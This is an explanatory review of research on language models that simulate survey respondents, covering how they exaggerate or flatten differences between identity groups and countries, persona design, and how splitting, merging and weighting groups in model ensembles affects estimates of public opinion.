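Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 American identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. For each identity, they collected 100 free-text answers from members, outsiders' imitations of members, and 100 answers from each model when it was told to speak as a member.

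They then tested whether the models sounded more like the members or the outsiders. Using six measures of similarity on four models gave 24 comparisons for a question about what life is like for the group in America, and 48 for two political questions. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Identity | Life in America (of 24) | Politics (of 48) |
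|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models' answers were also closer to outsiders' for Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48). Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone describing blind people, so a prompt with that label evokes outsiders' descriptions. The researchers found no such effect when the models judged whether a message was toxic or rephrased one positively.

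The models' answers also varied less within groups than people's did, by nearly every measure. On a five-position scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three positions. People placed their own answers on that scale, while GPT-3.5 placed the models' answers, which could explain part of the difference. But the models' answers were also less varied by measures based on the text itself.

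Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Names instead of labels.** Prompting with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "a Black man" usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants. It helped less for white identities.
- **More randomness.** Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, increased variety but not to the human level. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense. It then matched people only on a count of unusual words and phrases.
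- **Personas without demographic labels.** When the goal was only to collect many different ideas, descriptions of hobbies and habits, or even star signs, worked at least as well as race, gender or age. An Overton response may therefore not need demographic personas, though ideas from a persona with a hobby are not evidence of what any community thinks.

An appendix to the study reports that the models also exaggerated differences between identities, even more than the outsiders did. The same simulation can therefore overstate how much groups differ while understating the variation within each group.

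### Too much or too little difference between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measure only the gaps between groups, in this case countries. For each survey question, they average the countries' response distributions with equal weights and calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country and that average. Cultural divergence (CD) is the mean over all questions and countries, and Cultural Divergence Preservation (CDP) compares the simulation with real people:

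CD = (1 / |Q||C|) Σ_q Σ_c D_JS(p_c,q ‖ p̄_q)

CDP = CD_simulated / CD_human

Here |Q| and |C| are the numbers of questions and countries, p_c,q is the response distribution of country c on question q, and p̄_q is the average across countries. A CDP below 100% means flattening between countries, and one above 100% means caricature.

Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another support a policy. Each country's divergence from the 50% average is 0.0073 with base-2 logarithms, so this is the human CD.

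| Simulated support | Gap (points) | CDP |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 10 | 25% |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 100% |
| 70% and 30% | 40 | 415% |
| 40% and 60% | 20 | 100% |

The divergence grows approximately with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts CDP to a quarter and doubling it roughly quadruples CDP. The last row has a perfect score even though the model has swapped the two countries. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that CDP ignores direction and say it should not serve as a general measure of quality.

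One study tested four open models on six World Values Survey questions in six countries, and on a 50-item personality questionnaire in three countries. Each model simulated 300 people per country with each of three kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | CDP across eight tests |
|---|---|
| "Average" person born and living in the country | 184% to 501% |
| One-line persona assigned to the country and expanded into a short profile | 44% to 99% |
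| Profile with about thirty attributes | 14% to 59% |

Taking square roots gives a rough estimate of the gaps between countries. These gaps were about 1.4 to 2.2 times their real size with only a country label, and about 0.4 to 0.8 times with the detailed profiles. Some of the inflation with the country label may have come from prompting for an average person 300 times. In the example above, a model that always gave each country's majority answer would have a CDP above 4,000%. A high CDP can therefore result from too little variety within countries as well as from misrepresenting how countries differ.

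The detailed profiles usually came closest to each country's real distribution. With the larger Qwen model on the values questions, their average divergence from real answers was 0.085, compared with 0.247 for the country label. They would have done better on a conventional test, even though they preserved only 27% of the divergence between countries. Real countries gave fairly similar answers to these questions, so replacing each country's answers with the average across countries would have added little error. On the values survey, the resulting divergence would have been only 9% of the simulations' median error.

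The results from the detailed profiles do not prove that detail causes flattening between countries. Chae and colleagues drew the attributes from one fixed list for every country, so their simulated Kenyans and Germans had roughly the same mix of religions, incomes and political leanings. This removed some of the real reasons the two countries differ. A fairer test would draw each country's personas from its own census or survey records.

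### Party, gender, race and religion

The size of the distortion also depends on the trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos used average total variation distance to compare how much groups defined by a single trait differed from the American population in Pew's surveys and in GPT-4o-mini's simulations.

| Trait | Real groups | Simulated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.039 | 0.074 |
| Party | 0.071 | 0.130 |
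| Race | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Religion | 0.088 | 0.093 |

The model nearly doubled the differences by gender and party, but its average differences by race and religion were about the right size. In its output, party was the most divisive trait on 12 of 15 topics, whereas in the real data religion was the most divisive on most topics.

An accurate average can hide large errors on individual questions. Hispanic respondents' answers about worry over losing a job were a distance of 0.23 from the population's, but the model gave them exactly the same answers as the average American. On the question about worry over bills, the model made people earning $100,000 or more two and a half times as distinctive as they were. Sampling noise and run-to-run variation also affect the averages.

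Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the simulated groups were more divided internally than the real ones, a pattern they call "a hedge, not a caricature". They measured this with entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when answers are evenly spread. For groups defined by one trait, simulated entropy was 0.18 nats too high, about the increase when answers to a yes-or-no question shift from an 80–20 split to 60–40. Half of the excess came from simulated refusals to answer.

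In Bang and colleagues' simulations, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times its real size, while the spread within each party was only 41% to 91% of the real spread. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three models they used, produced the widest gap and the narrowest spread.

The form of the question probably explains much of this disagreement. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked the model to divide 1,000 imaginary people among the answers, which encourages it to put some people in every category. Bang and colleagues asked it to answer as one person at a time, and a thousand answers from a typical Republican do not reproduce the range of views in the party. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also note that the distributions became more concentrated when their models role-played individuals. A designer could therefore change how varied a community appears just by changing the form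 of the prompt.

### How the two distortions combine

A wide gap between groups and a narrow spread within them both make a label seem to determine people's opinions. If two parties are equal in size and the gap between their average positions equals the standard deviation within each party, party explains 20% of the variance. The table shows the effect of changing the gap and the spread by roughly as much as one of the models that Bang and colleagues tested did.

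| Simulation | Share of variance explained by party |
|---|---|
| Real gap and spread | 20% |
| Gap 1.8 times as wide | 45% |
| Spread 0.6 times as wide | 41% |
| Both | 69% |

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how much of the variation in answers group labels explain, comparing simulated respondents with real ones from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among real respondents and 60% to 69% in the simulations. The simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was typically two to four times too wide, and the simulations misidentified the group with the strongest support in 50% to 72% of cases. Some of the excess is probably noise, because only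 about 100 simulated people answered each question while the human figures came from the full surveys, but that noise could not account for a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) found that models mostly flattened the differences between groups. The study gave eleven open models 15 demographic details about each real survey respondent and eight of the person's earlier answers. The simulated differences between groups were typically about a fifth of their real size. The models reproduced 76% of the real differences in circumstances, such as savings or debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes.

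The models did worst on religion and ethnic origin. In the Pew data, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models reversed the order. A simple statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions recovered 74% of the typical difference between groups in the Pew data, so much of that difference was predictable.

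The differences that did appear came mainly from the label. Wang, Shan and Ku gave models each respondent's earlier answers along with the demographic profile of another person chosen at random. When they grouped the Pew results by these false profiles, the models reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups, compared with 12% when they grouped them by respondents' true traits. A model can thus rely heavily on a label and still underestimate how much groups differ.

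The choice of comparisons explains part of the conflict with Chen, Zhu and Zheng. The finding of shrunken differences covers only pairs of groups whose real answers differed by at least five points, so it could not reveal differences the model invented between groups that largely agreed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng included questions on which groups barely differed, where almost any error widens the gap. If a model put every pair of groups 15 points apart, it would shrink a real gap of 30 points and exaggerate one of 5. Rennard and Xypolopoulos saw something similar across traits, which GPT-4o-mini treated as more equally divisive than they are. The models, surveys and prompts also differed, so the choice of comparisons is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

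### What finer division changes

The risk of caricature is clearest with a broad label such as a country or a party, especially when the prompt asks for a typical member. Adding traits can reduce the exaggeration, but it can also overcorrect, as it did when the simulated countries went from too different to too similar. In the study by Wang, Shan and Ku, however, shortening the profiles from 15 traits to as few as four did not make the models better at reproducing differences on the remaining traits. This is another reason to doubt that the length of a description causes the flattening between groups. Models also tend to drop traits from combined personas, so two cells that differ in one trait may receive nearly the same answers.

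Finer division does even less to increase variety within groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) divided 640 Korean personas by sex, age, education and region, with four in each cell. Each persona also had its own written life story. On the original survey questionnaire, two personas from the same cell chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents.

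On eight policy questions, GPT-6-sol's overall answers with these personas differed from national survey results by an average of 31 points. The gap was 30 points when the prompt contained only the four demographic traits and 39 when it named only the nationality, so adding the life stories did not improve the average match. The personas matched the direction of the differences between groups no better than chance, with 49 matches, 51 reversals and ten ties in 110 comparisons.

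Designers who want realistic variety therefore have to add it within each cell, and random answers do this poorly. Bang and colleagues compared simulated people with real respondents who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse or added backstories made one model's personas less like party stereotypes, but mainly by making their answers more erratic. These personas were only 33% to 59% as consistent as the real people.

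Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and issues on which it departs from its party. Personas with less interest in politics depart more often. After the researchers adjusted the answers to match the totals and party breakdowns in a separate sample of real respondents, these personas were 95% as consistent as people. They also reproduced the relations between opinions better than other personas with similar consistency. The method needs survey data for the adjustment, and its errors were larger than the differences between two human samples.

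When a model estimates a whole distribution, dividing groups more finely can instead make the estimated answers too spread out. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that excess entropy rose from 0.18 nats with one trait to 0.21 with two and 0.23 with three. Splitting a community can therefore make the members of each part seem too alike or too divided, depending on how the designer obtains the answers.

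### Testing on questions where groups agree

Simulated groups can disagree on questions where the real groups agree. To measure this, Chen, Zhu and Zheng count "spurious splits", cases in which real groups are at most 10 points apart but simulated ones are at least 25 points apart. On the World Values Survey questions, the rate reached 41% for one of their models. A designer who relied on such a simulation could add communities to an ensemble to represent a disagreement that does not exist.

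Even a test that includes these questions can hide errors if it averages over all questions. Suppose that two countries support one policy at 70% and 30% and are both at 50% on another. A model that predicts 64% and 36% on both policies underestimates the first gap by 12 points and predicts a 28-point gap on the second, where there is none. Its CDP is about 96%, which looks almost perfect. Calculating a ratio for each question does not solve this, because dividing by a real gap at or near zero gives undefined or enormous values. Reporting the error in percentage points is safer, with separate results for questions on which the groups agree and questions on which they differ.

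Broad groups in large surveys are best for checking whether an ensemble creates false disagreement, because small samples can hide agreement or suggest it by chance. For instance, an ensemble that put Democratic men and women 25 points apart on legal abortion would show a conflict that doesn't exist, since their real gap is only two points.

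## What splitting or merging groups does to coverage and influence

Splitting a community adds a model to the ensemble, but that model may only produce views the ensemble already covers. Depending on the weights, the split can also give the community more influence over the answer, even though its members' views have not changed.

### Counting views instead of voices

For Overton pluralism, the number of voices matters less than the number of distinct views that reach the answer. The formulas for Wu and Bodhwani's two measures, coverage and validity, are:

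Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

H is the set of distinct views people support, M is the set of distinct views the system presents, and M ∩ H is the set of views in both.

Suppose that people support five positions on abortion: legal in every case, legal up to a certain week, legal only after rape or to protect the woman's health, illegal in every case, and a matter for each state. An ensemble with one voice per party presents two of them, so its coverage is 40% and its validity 100%. Crossing party, age and race gives fifty voices, but coverage stays at 40% if each one repeats its party's position. If one voice instead presents a position that nobody supports, validity falls to two of three distinct views, or 67%. An evaluator who mistakenly counted comments instead of distinct views would report that 49 of 50 were valid.

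Merging duplicates is therefore part of the measurement, and with free text it requires judging when two sentences express the same view. Duplicates are common. In the dataset described in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which pairs each situation with several perspectives, only 48% of the sets were free of redundant perspectives before filtering. The set H also depends on who proposed the views and who judged them reasonable, and Wu and Bodhwani want datasets to record both.

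Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested whether more personas produce more varied opinions. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real users, and another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer. Going from 5 to 20 personas added new opinions but barely increased the average distance between opinions. When Yao divided the 20 personas at random into four groups of five, between 59% and 82% of one group's opinion clusters had no close match in another group. Some of this difference is chance, because two halves of the answers that a model gave without a persona also differed in about 30% of their clusters.

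Describing each persona in more detail helped less than adding personas. One sentence giving an occupation produced most of the gain in variety on most models, and adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety on three of the seven models. Full biographies raised the number of distinct opinion clusters by 46% when each persona answered alone, but by only 15% when five personas read one another's answers. This favours collecting comments separately, as Modular Pluralism does, before combining them.

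Yao measured how much opinions differed, not whether anyone holds them, and acknowledges that the measures could reward implausible opinions. The results were less favourable when *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared generated book reviews with human ones. With persona prompts, the best model covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but every model covered considerably fewer of their perspectives. For example, a set of generated reviews could discuss a novel's ending without including the opinion that it ruins the book. Training may not solve the problem, since *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to play personas made the simulated population less varied without making individual personas more faithful.

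In health care, Zhong and colleagues found that coverage dropped when they used fewer than six personas, and was 38% with only one. They used six to match the number of models in Modular Pluralism, and say they could have used fewer.

### Political, continental and mixed pools

*Modular Pluralism* directly compares different ways to divide communities. Besides the six political models, the team trained one model per continent on CultureBank, a collection of texts about cultural norms. They tested the political pool, the continental pool and a pool combining the two. Each cell in the table gives the number for Llama-2-13B as the main model first, then the number for ChatGPT.

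| Test | Political | Continental | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton: share of relevant values covered | 15%, 29% | 16%, 26% | 25%, 38% |
| Steering towards a stated value (higher is better) | 0.483, 0.730 | 0.376, 0.605 | 0.534, 0.783 |
| Steering on US survey questions (lower is better) | 0.275, 0.346 | 0.418, 0.475 | 0.417, 0.470 |
| Distance from target answers on moral choices | 0.219, 0.153 | 0.189, 0.140 | 0.167, 0.136 |
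| Distance from national surveys | 0.299, 0.316 | 0.319, 0.322 | 0.277, 0.300 |

The mixed pool did best on four of the five tests with both main models. On the American questions, adding continental models made the results much worse. For steering, the main model has to choose one comment, and comments from other continents give it more unsuitable options. (The team's main test on these questions used accuracy, for which higher is better. The table marks lower scores as better here, and the text confirms that the continental models hurt.)

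The continental pool was slightly worse than the political pool at matching national surveys, even though continental models seem most suited to that test. A continent is a very broad community, and texts about customs may reveal little about opinions on public affairs. The mixed pool had more models than either of the others, and the comparison did not include an equally large pool of political models, so part of the mixed pool's advantage may come from having more comments of any kind. The Overton test also favours a pool that supplies more material, because it measured coverage but not validity.

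A more controlled experiment kept the six political models and added one more, which the team calls patching. Adding an Asian model reduced the Jensen–Shannon distance (JSD) from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2% on average, and adding an African model reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7%. Results for unrelated countries stayed about the same.

With equal weights, a seventh model supplies one-seventh of the mixture. If its distribution matched Nigeria's exactly, the total variation distance (TV) would fall by one-seventh, or 14%. By this standard, a 6.7% reduction in JSD from a single model for all of Africa is substantial, although JSD does not shrink in exactly the same way as TV. A larger correction would require giving the African model more weight on Nigerian questions, and that weight would be inappropriate for American ones.

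In an Overton response, a new community's comment also has to be included in the summary, which reflected only 51.2% of comments on average (57.7% for models trained on Reddit and 44.7% for those trained on news). If each comment independently has a 51% chance of appearing, a view that three communities express has an 88% chance of appearing at least once. Splitting a large community into three similar ones could therefore make its view more prominent without adding a new view.

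### Why splitting can buy votes

In a weighted mixture, the effect of splitting a group depends on the weights. Suppose that a group has weight w and response distribution d. A designer divides it into m parts, where part j contains a share sⱼ of the group's members and has distribution dⱼ. Under population weights, part j receives weight wsⱼ, so together the parts contribute:

Σ wsⱼdⱼ = w Σ sⱼdⱼ = wd

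The last step requires the parts to average to the whole, Σ sⱼdⱼ = d. If they do, the split leaves every group's total contribution unchanged, so the mixture stays the same. For the same reason, merging the parts again doesn't change the mixture.

Real respondents always meet this condition if each belongs to exactly one part, but a language model's predictions may not. In Pew's abortion figures, support is 26% among conservative Republicans and 53% among moderate and liberal ones. The weighted average matches the party's 36% if conservatives make up about 63% of the party. Suppose a model correctly predicts 36% for "Republicans", but 10% for the conservatives and 50% for the others. The weighted average of the two parts is now about 25%. If Republicans have half the weight in the ensemble, splitting them lowers its overall support by more than five points. A designer can detect this inconsistency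 without survey answers by comparing the model's prediction for the whole group with the weighted average of its parts, but needs a survey to find out which is closer to the truth.

Equal weights behave differently. If an ensemble has k groups and the designer splits one of them into m parts, the parts together hold this share of the weight:

m / (k + m − 1)

With two groups, splitting one into three gives that side three-quarters of the weight. In the two-party example, if there are three Democratic voices at 84% support for legal abortion and still one Republican voice at 36%, the ensemble's answer rises from 60% to 72%. With ten identical Democratic voices, it would be 80%.

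This could happen unintentionally in a system like Modular Pluralism, where two of the six political models are left-leaning. If a developer added models for two more left-leaning forums because good training text was available, the left's share of an equally weighted mixture would rise from one-third to one-half.

### Clones in voting and AI training

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem with candidates. In 1987, Tideman introduced a criterion called independence of clones, which a voting rule satisfies if adding a near-copy of a candidate does not change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers and an algorithm learns a reward, or score, for each answer.

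The standard algorithm ranks answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the dataset. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 70% of the time and A to C 40% of the time. A's average win rate is then 55%. Adding two near-copies of C to the dataset lowers that average to 47.5%, although nobody's preferences have changed. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard algorithm is not robust to such clones.

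Their alternative weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. For example, three answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9,1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The original and its copy have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this algorithm is robust to near-copies, provided that people value similar answers similarly and the dataset accurately reflects their preferences between every pair.

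Both algorithms were also trained on descriptions of Paris, with a language model simulating three types of annotator. Adding clones changed the standard algorithm's top-ranked topic from romance to art but hardly affected the weighted algorithm. This is a constructed case, so it does not show how often clones cause problems in practice.

The connection to ensembles is an analogy, because the clones in that work are answers rather than communities. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies the more general problem of weighting any set of objects with distances between them, such as the tasks in a benchmark or the questions in a voting advice tool. Similar objects share weight, so they don't gain influence by being numerous. A designer could apply this to community models by measuring the distances between their response distributions. Three nearly identical Democratic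 voices would then share about half the weight, and the answer in the two-party example would return to about 60%.

However, weights of this kind are wrong for estimating public opinion. Suppose three groups of equal size support a policy at 80%, 80% and 20%, so that population support is 60%. Clone-resistant weights would treat the first two groups as near-copies and give them about a quarter of the weight each, for an estimate of about 50%, even though together they contain twice as many people as the third. Sharing weight among similar communities makes sense when the aim is to give distinct views equal prominence. An ensemble meant to match a population doesn't need it, because population weights already prevent a group from gaining influence by splitting.

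### Overlapping groups

When communities overlap, population weights count some people more than once. Consider 100 people in two communities:

| Membership | People | Support a policy |
|---|---|---|
| First community only | 50 | 20% |
| Both communities | 30 | 80% |
| Second community only | 20 | 50% |

In total, 44 of the 100 people support the policy. Support is 42.5% among the first community's 80 members and 68% among the second's 50. Averaging these figures, weighted by membership, gives 52% because the 30 people who belong to both communities count twice.

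The designer can treat the three rows as separate groups, or count each person in both communities as half a member of each. The second option changes the communities' sizes and response distributions, and gives the correct 44%. Either way, the designer needs to know who belongs to both communities and what they think. Surveys can provide this for religion and party, but public vote totals on subreddits do not show which users belong to several communities.

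### The cost of multiplying shares

Demographic cells do not overlap, but multiplying the separate shares of their traits, as Wu and colleagues do, can give them the wrong sizes. The error depends on the co-occurrence ratio:

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio of a combination's true share to the product of its two traits' shares is 1 if the traits are independent. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report a ratio of 0.14 for the rarest combinations in their American data, such as Black Republicans and Republican atheists, so multiplying the shares overestimates these groups about sevenfold. If 12% of a population were Black and 30% Republican, multiplying would give 3.6% for Black Republicans, but at a ratio of 0.14 the true figure would be 0.5%. It would also give 8.4% for Black people who are not Republicans, instead of 11.5%.

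These errors can cancel in the national total. Suppose support in each cell is a baseline plus one effect for race and one for party. The total then depends only on how many people belong to each race and each party, and multiplying the shares preserves those numbers. Opinions in real groups are nearly additive in this way, so badly wrong cell sizes may do little harm to a national estimate. The errors matter more when traits interact, or when someone uses the cells to describe one group, for example to estimate the racial make-up of Republicans.

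Removing cells can do more damage, because it changes the share of people with each trait. For the Belgian question about Germany's influence, a language model discarded the combinations of traits it classed as implausible, and Wu and colleagues publish the 29 groups that remained. These include working-age Muslims without a university education, but no university-educated Muslims and no Muslims aged 65 or over. The table compares the weights of some Belgians before and after the removal.

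| Group | Before filtering | After filtering, population weights | After filtering, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | 24% | 24% | 45% |
| Muslim | 5.9% | 2.5% | 14% |
| Muslim with a university education | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

The 2.7% figure was calculated as if education and religion were independent, so it may be too high, but the true figure is certainly not zero. The filter removed real people and cut the weight of Muslims by more than half. Equal weights more than make up for that loss but cannot restore the missing groups. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude valid minority combinations. A safer procedure would keep rare cells and give them small weights.

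### Why equal weights did slightly better

Despite such distortions, equal weights matched national surveys slightly better than population weights did. Wu and colleagues tested both weightings using four main models and two sets of questions, and equal weights gave a lower JSD in seven of the eight comparisons. The average JSD was 0.274 with equal weights and 0.280 with population weights on GlobalOpinionQA, and 0.275 and 0.279 on *VITAL*. These differences are small compared with the system's lead over Modular Pluralism. On a measure that accounts for the order of the answers, population weights did slightly better in two of the eight comparisons.

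Wu and colleagues also tested inverse weights, which are proportional to one minus a group's population share. These scored almost the same as equal weights because the two methods produce nearly the same weights. In the Belgian example, the largest group would get 3.2% of the weight and the smallest 3.6%, compared with 3.4% for every group under equal weights.

The team attributes the result to larger errors in the predictions for larger groups, which meant that population weights gave more influence to worse predictions. The relationship was weak, with rank correlations between a group's weight and its error ranging from −0.01 to 0.14 across sets of countries. In middle-resource countries on VITAL, the most heavily weighted third of groups had 20.5% more error than the least heavily weighted third, but in high-resource countries on GlobalOpinionQA the difference was only 1.8%. The researchers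 measured each group's error against the national distribution instead of the group's own answers, so the test does not show that the model predicts large groups' own answers less accurately.

Averaging may also explain part of the advantage. If the errors for different groups are partly independent, spreading the weight more evenly cancels more of them. Under population weights, a few large groups dominate, so the 29 Belgian groups are equivalent to about 15 or 16 equally weighted ones by a standard formula (one divided by the sum of the squared weights). The population weights were also only approximate, so the experiment did not test how well accurate ones would work.

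The system's accuracy levelled off once it used the 20 to 30 opinions with the largest population weights, though Mistral-7B did best on *VITAL* with a single opinion. Keeping only these top opinions saves computation on a national estimate, but their number is a poor guide to how many voices an Overton response needs. In the Belgian example, keeping only the top 20 would almost certainly remove every Muslim voice but barely change the national figures.

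### Matching the weights to the aim

Wu and Bodhwani argue that three goals can justify different weights: estimating how common opinions are, giving perspectives equal visibility, and helping the worst-served group. The table applies this argument to splitting groups.

| Aim | Suitable weights | Effect of splitting a group |
|---|---|---|
| Match a population's response distribution | Population shares of groups that do not overlap | None, if the parts average to the whole |
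| Give communities equal influence | Equal weights for a list of communities fixed in advance | More influence for the group that was split |
| Cover the range of views | Equal space for each distinct view, after merging duplicates | Useful only if a part contributes a new view |
| Steer towards one group | All the weight on that group, with any subgroups weighted by their share of it | None, if the parts average to the whole |
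| Improve results for the worst-served group | More weight for the group with the largest error | A different group may become the worst served |

Equal weights scored better in one system with approximate population weights, but that advantage could disappear or reverse if someone divided the same population differently. The result is therefore not a good reason to use equal weights for every population estimate. A designer with survey data can compare both options on past questions. Without such data, population weights are easier to defend for population estimates, because the result does not depend on how many categories the designer chose for age or religion.

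Equal weights are more appropriate for a tool that supports public discussion, where the developer may want small communities to be as visible as large ones. The developer then has to justify the list of communities, since each one listed gets the same weight, and tell users that the result does not estimate public opinion.

Helping the worst-served group requires reliable data on every group. Such data is harder to get with finer division, because some small groups will have large measured errors by chance. With thirty respondents per group, the one that appears worst served may just have the least representative sample.
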